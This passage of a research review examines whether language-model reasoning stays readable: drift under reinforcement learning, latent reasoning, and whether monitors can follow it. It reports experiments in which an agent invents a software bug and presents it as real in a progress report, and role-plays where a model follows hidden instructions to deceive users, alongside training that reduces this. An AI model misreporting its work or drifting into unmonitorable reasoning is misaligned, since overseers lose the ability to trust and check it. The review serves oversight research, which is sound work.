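Illegible text in a model's reasoning may still contribute to its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing this text made models perform considerably worse.

To find out when drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths, once with reinforcement learning and once on written solutions. They cut off each model's reasoning at various points and asked other language models, which hadn't seen the question, to guess the model's answer. A negative number in the last column below means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions.

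| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and only their reasoning drifted. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning new tasks. That is plausible, but testing three models on one set of problems can't rule out some other difference between Qwen and the other two. Sullivan and Koller also had copies of each model read one another's reasoning. Llama copies had more trouble following one another after reinforcement learning than after training on written solutions, and so did Gemma copies, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.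 If so, a second model trained the same way might be a poor monitor of the first.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and they take this as a warning that readable reasoning may cost performance. The proof depends on how they measure drift:

drift = average over prompts of Σ P(z, y) · log(P(z, y) / π(z, y))

Here P is the probability of reasoning z followed by answer y in human language, and π is the model's probability of the same pair. Because the measure includes the answer, a model can drift without changing a word of its reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would write. If the model errs once in a thousand attempts, its drift is 0.37. If it errs once in a million, its drift is 1.06, and if it never errs, its drift is infinite. Sullivan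 and Koller acknowledge that drift can lie entirely in the answers, but they argue that the meaning of the reasoning must then have changed. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a more capable model has to write less readable text. The result for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is more direct evidence of a trade-off, but it is only one case.

Drift can also mislead a researcher if a model's states stay close to words but the words change meaning. If a model came to use "dog" for the price of grooming, a lens might still print "dog", and the researcher would think it meant the animal. Common tests of readability could miss this. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently, and that reasoning can be coherent line by line and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in.

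Reasoning can remain readable even if it is not in ordinary language. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats natural language as a bottleneck, but proposes that models work in designed languages, such as the proof language Lean. People can learn to read these languages, and software can check what is written in them.

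### Training what a model would say

If models reason with representations of things they might say, then training a model to say something in a given situation should change how it reasons in that situation, even when it isn't asked to say anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this prediction with counterfactual reflection training.

Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 unfinished task transcripts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and added a question to each, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the transcript and question alone. They did not train it on how to continue the task.

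Nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests. In one test, the model was given 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself, and was asked for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive a user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the Jacobian lens before the model answered.

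To find out whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers removed the vectors for such words:

| Test | Original model | After training | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

For the invented bugs, removing the vectors undid most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. For the hidden instructions, removing the vectors also raised the original model's score, to 0.48, so part of the effect there is unrelated to the new training. Nanda likes the technique but thinks various theories of how models work could have motivated it, so its success is little evidence for this one. The removal experiment is more specific evidence, because it links the better behaviour to vectors for particular words.

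It doesn't show that the new representations are English, though. Researchers could train one copy of the model on English reflections and another on French ones, then remove the vectors for "honest" or for *honnête* from each. If removing the English vectors affected both copies equally, the training would have changed a shared representation close to English. If each copy depended on the words of its own reflections, the training would have created representations more tied to the language used.

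The same approach might help keep latent reasoning readable. Developers could interrupt a model between vectors and train it to explain its current step. But a model might learn to give good explanations without using them to reach its answer, so developers would still need to remove or change the relevant vectors and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Will the link last?

The main reason to expect readable representations to last is that models learn most of their concepts by predicting text. Later training therefore starts from directions that are already close to words, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), choosing a token also helps the model by allowing precise computation, although it risks committing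 the model to an early mistake. Some designers of latent reasoning deliberately restore the link to words. For example, *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) mixes the model's word predictions into each vector to keep the reasoning stable.

However, latent reasoning removes much of the pull that Nanda describes. Coconut feeds a vector back into the model's own first layer, and training assigns no word scores at that position, so only the words that come afterwards still pull the vector towards W_U. If a model were trained for a long time and rewarded only for correct answers, its circuits might come to share directions that work well as input to the first layer but have little to do with words. Nanda warns of this kind of drift. He also expects larger models to do more reasoning in a single pass, which would mean they write out fewer steps.

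The evidence suggests that models that learn latent reasoning from written solutions will keep reasoning in representations close to words. There is little evidence about models that might learn it from rewards alone, since none of these studies includes a successful example. It would be most useful to follow such a model through training. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the logit lens to tasks in which the correct value at every step is known, and researchers could repeat that measurement at each checkpoint. If accuracy rose while the logit lens recovered fewer of the values, they could train a probe to look for the missing ones. A successful probe would show that the values were still represented but had moved away from the word directions.

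Researchers would also need to change the vectors. In Carmen's problem, replacing the "30" in Coconut's vector with "20" should change the answer from 70 to 60. If the answer stayed at 70, the readable number was probably not the one the model used.

Neither test would show which language the vectors are closest to, because "30" is written the same way in English and French. To find out, researchers would need problems whose intermediate steps are ordinary words, and models trained on written solutions in different languages.
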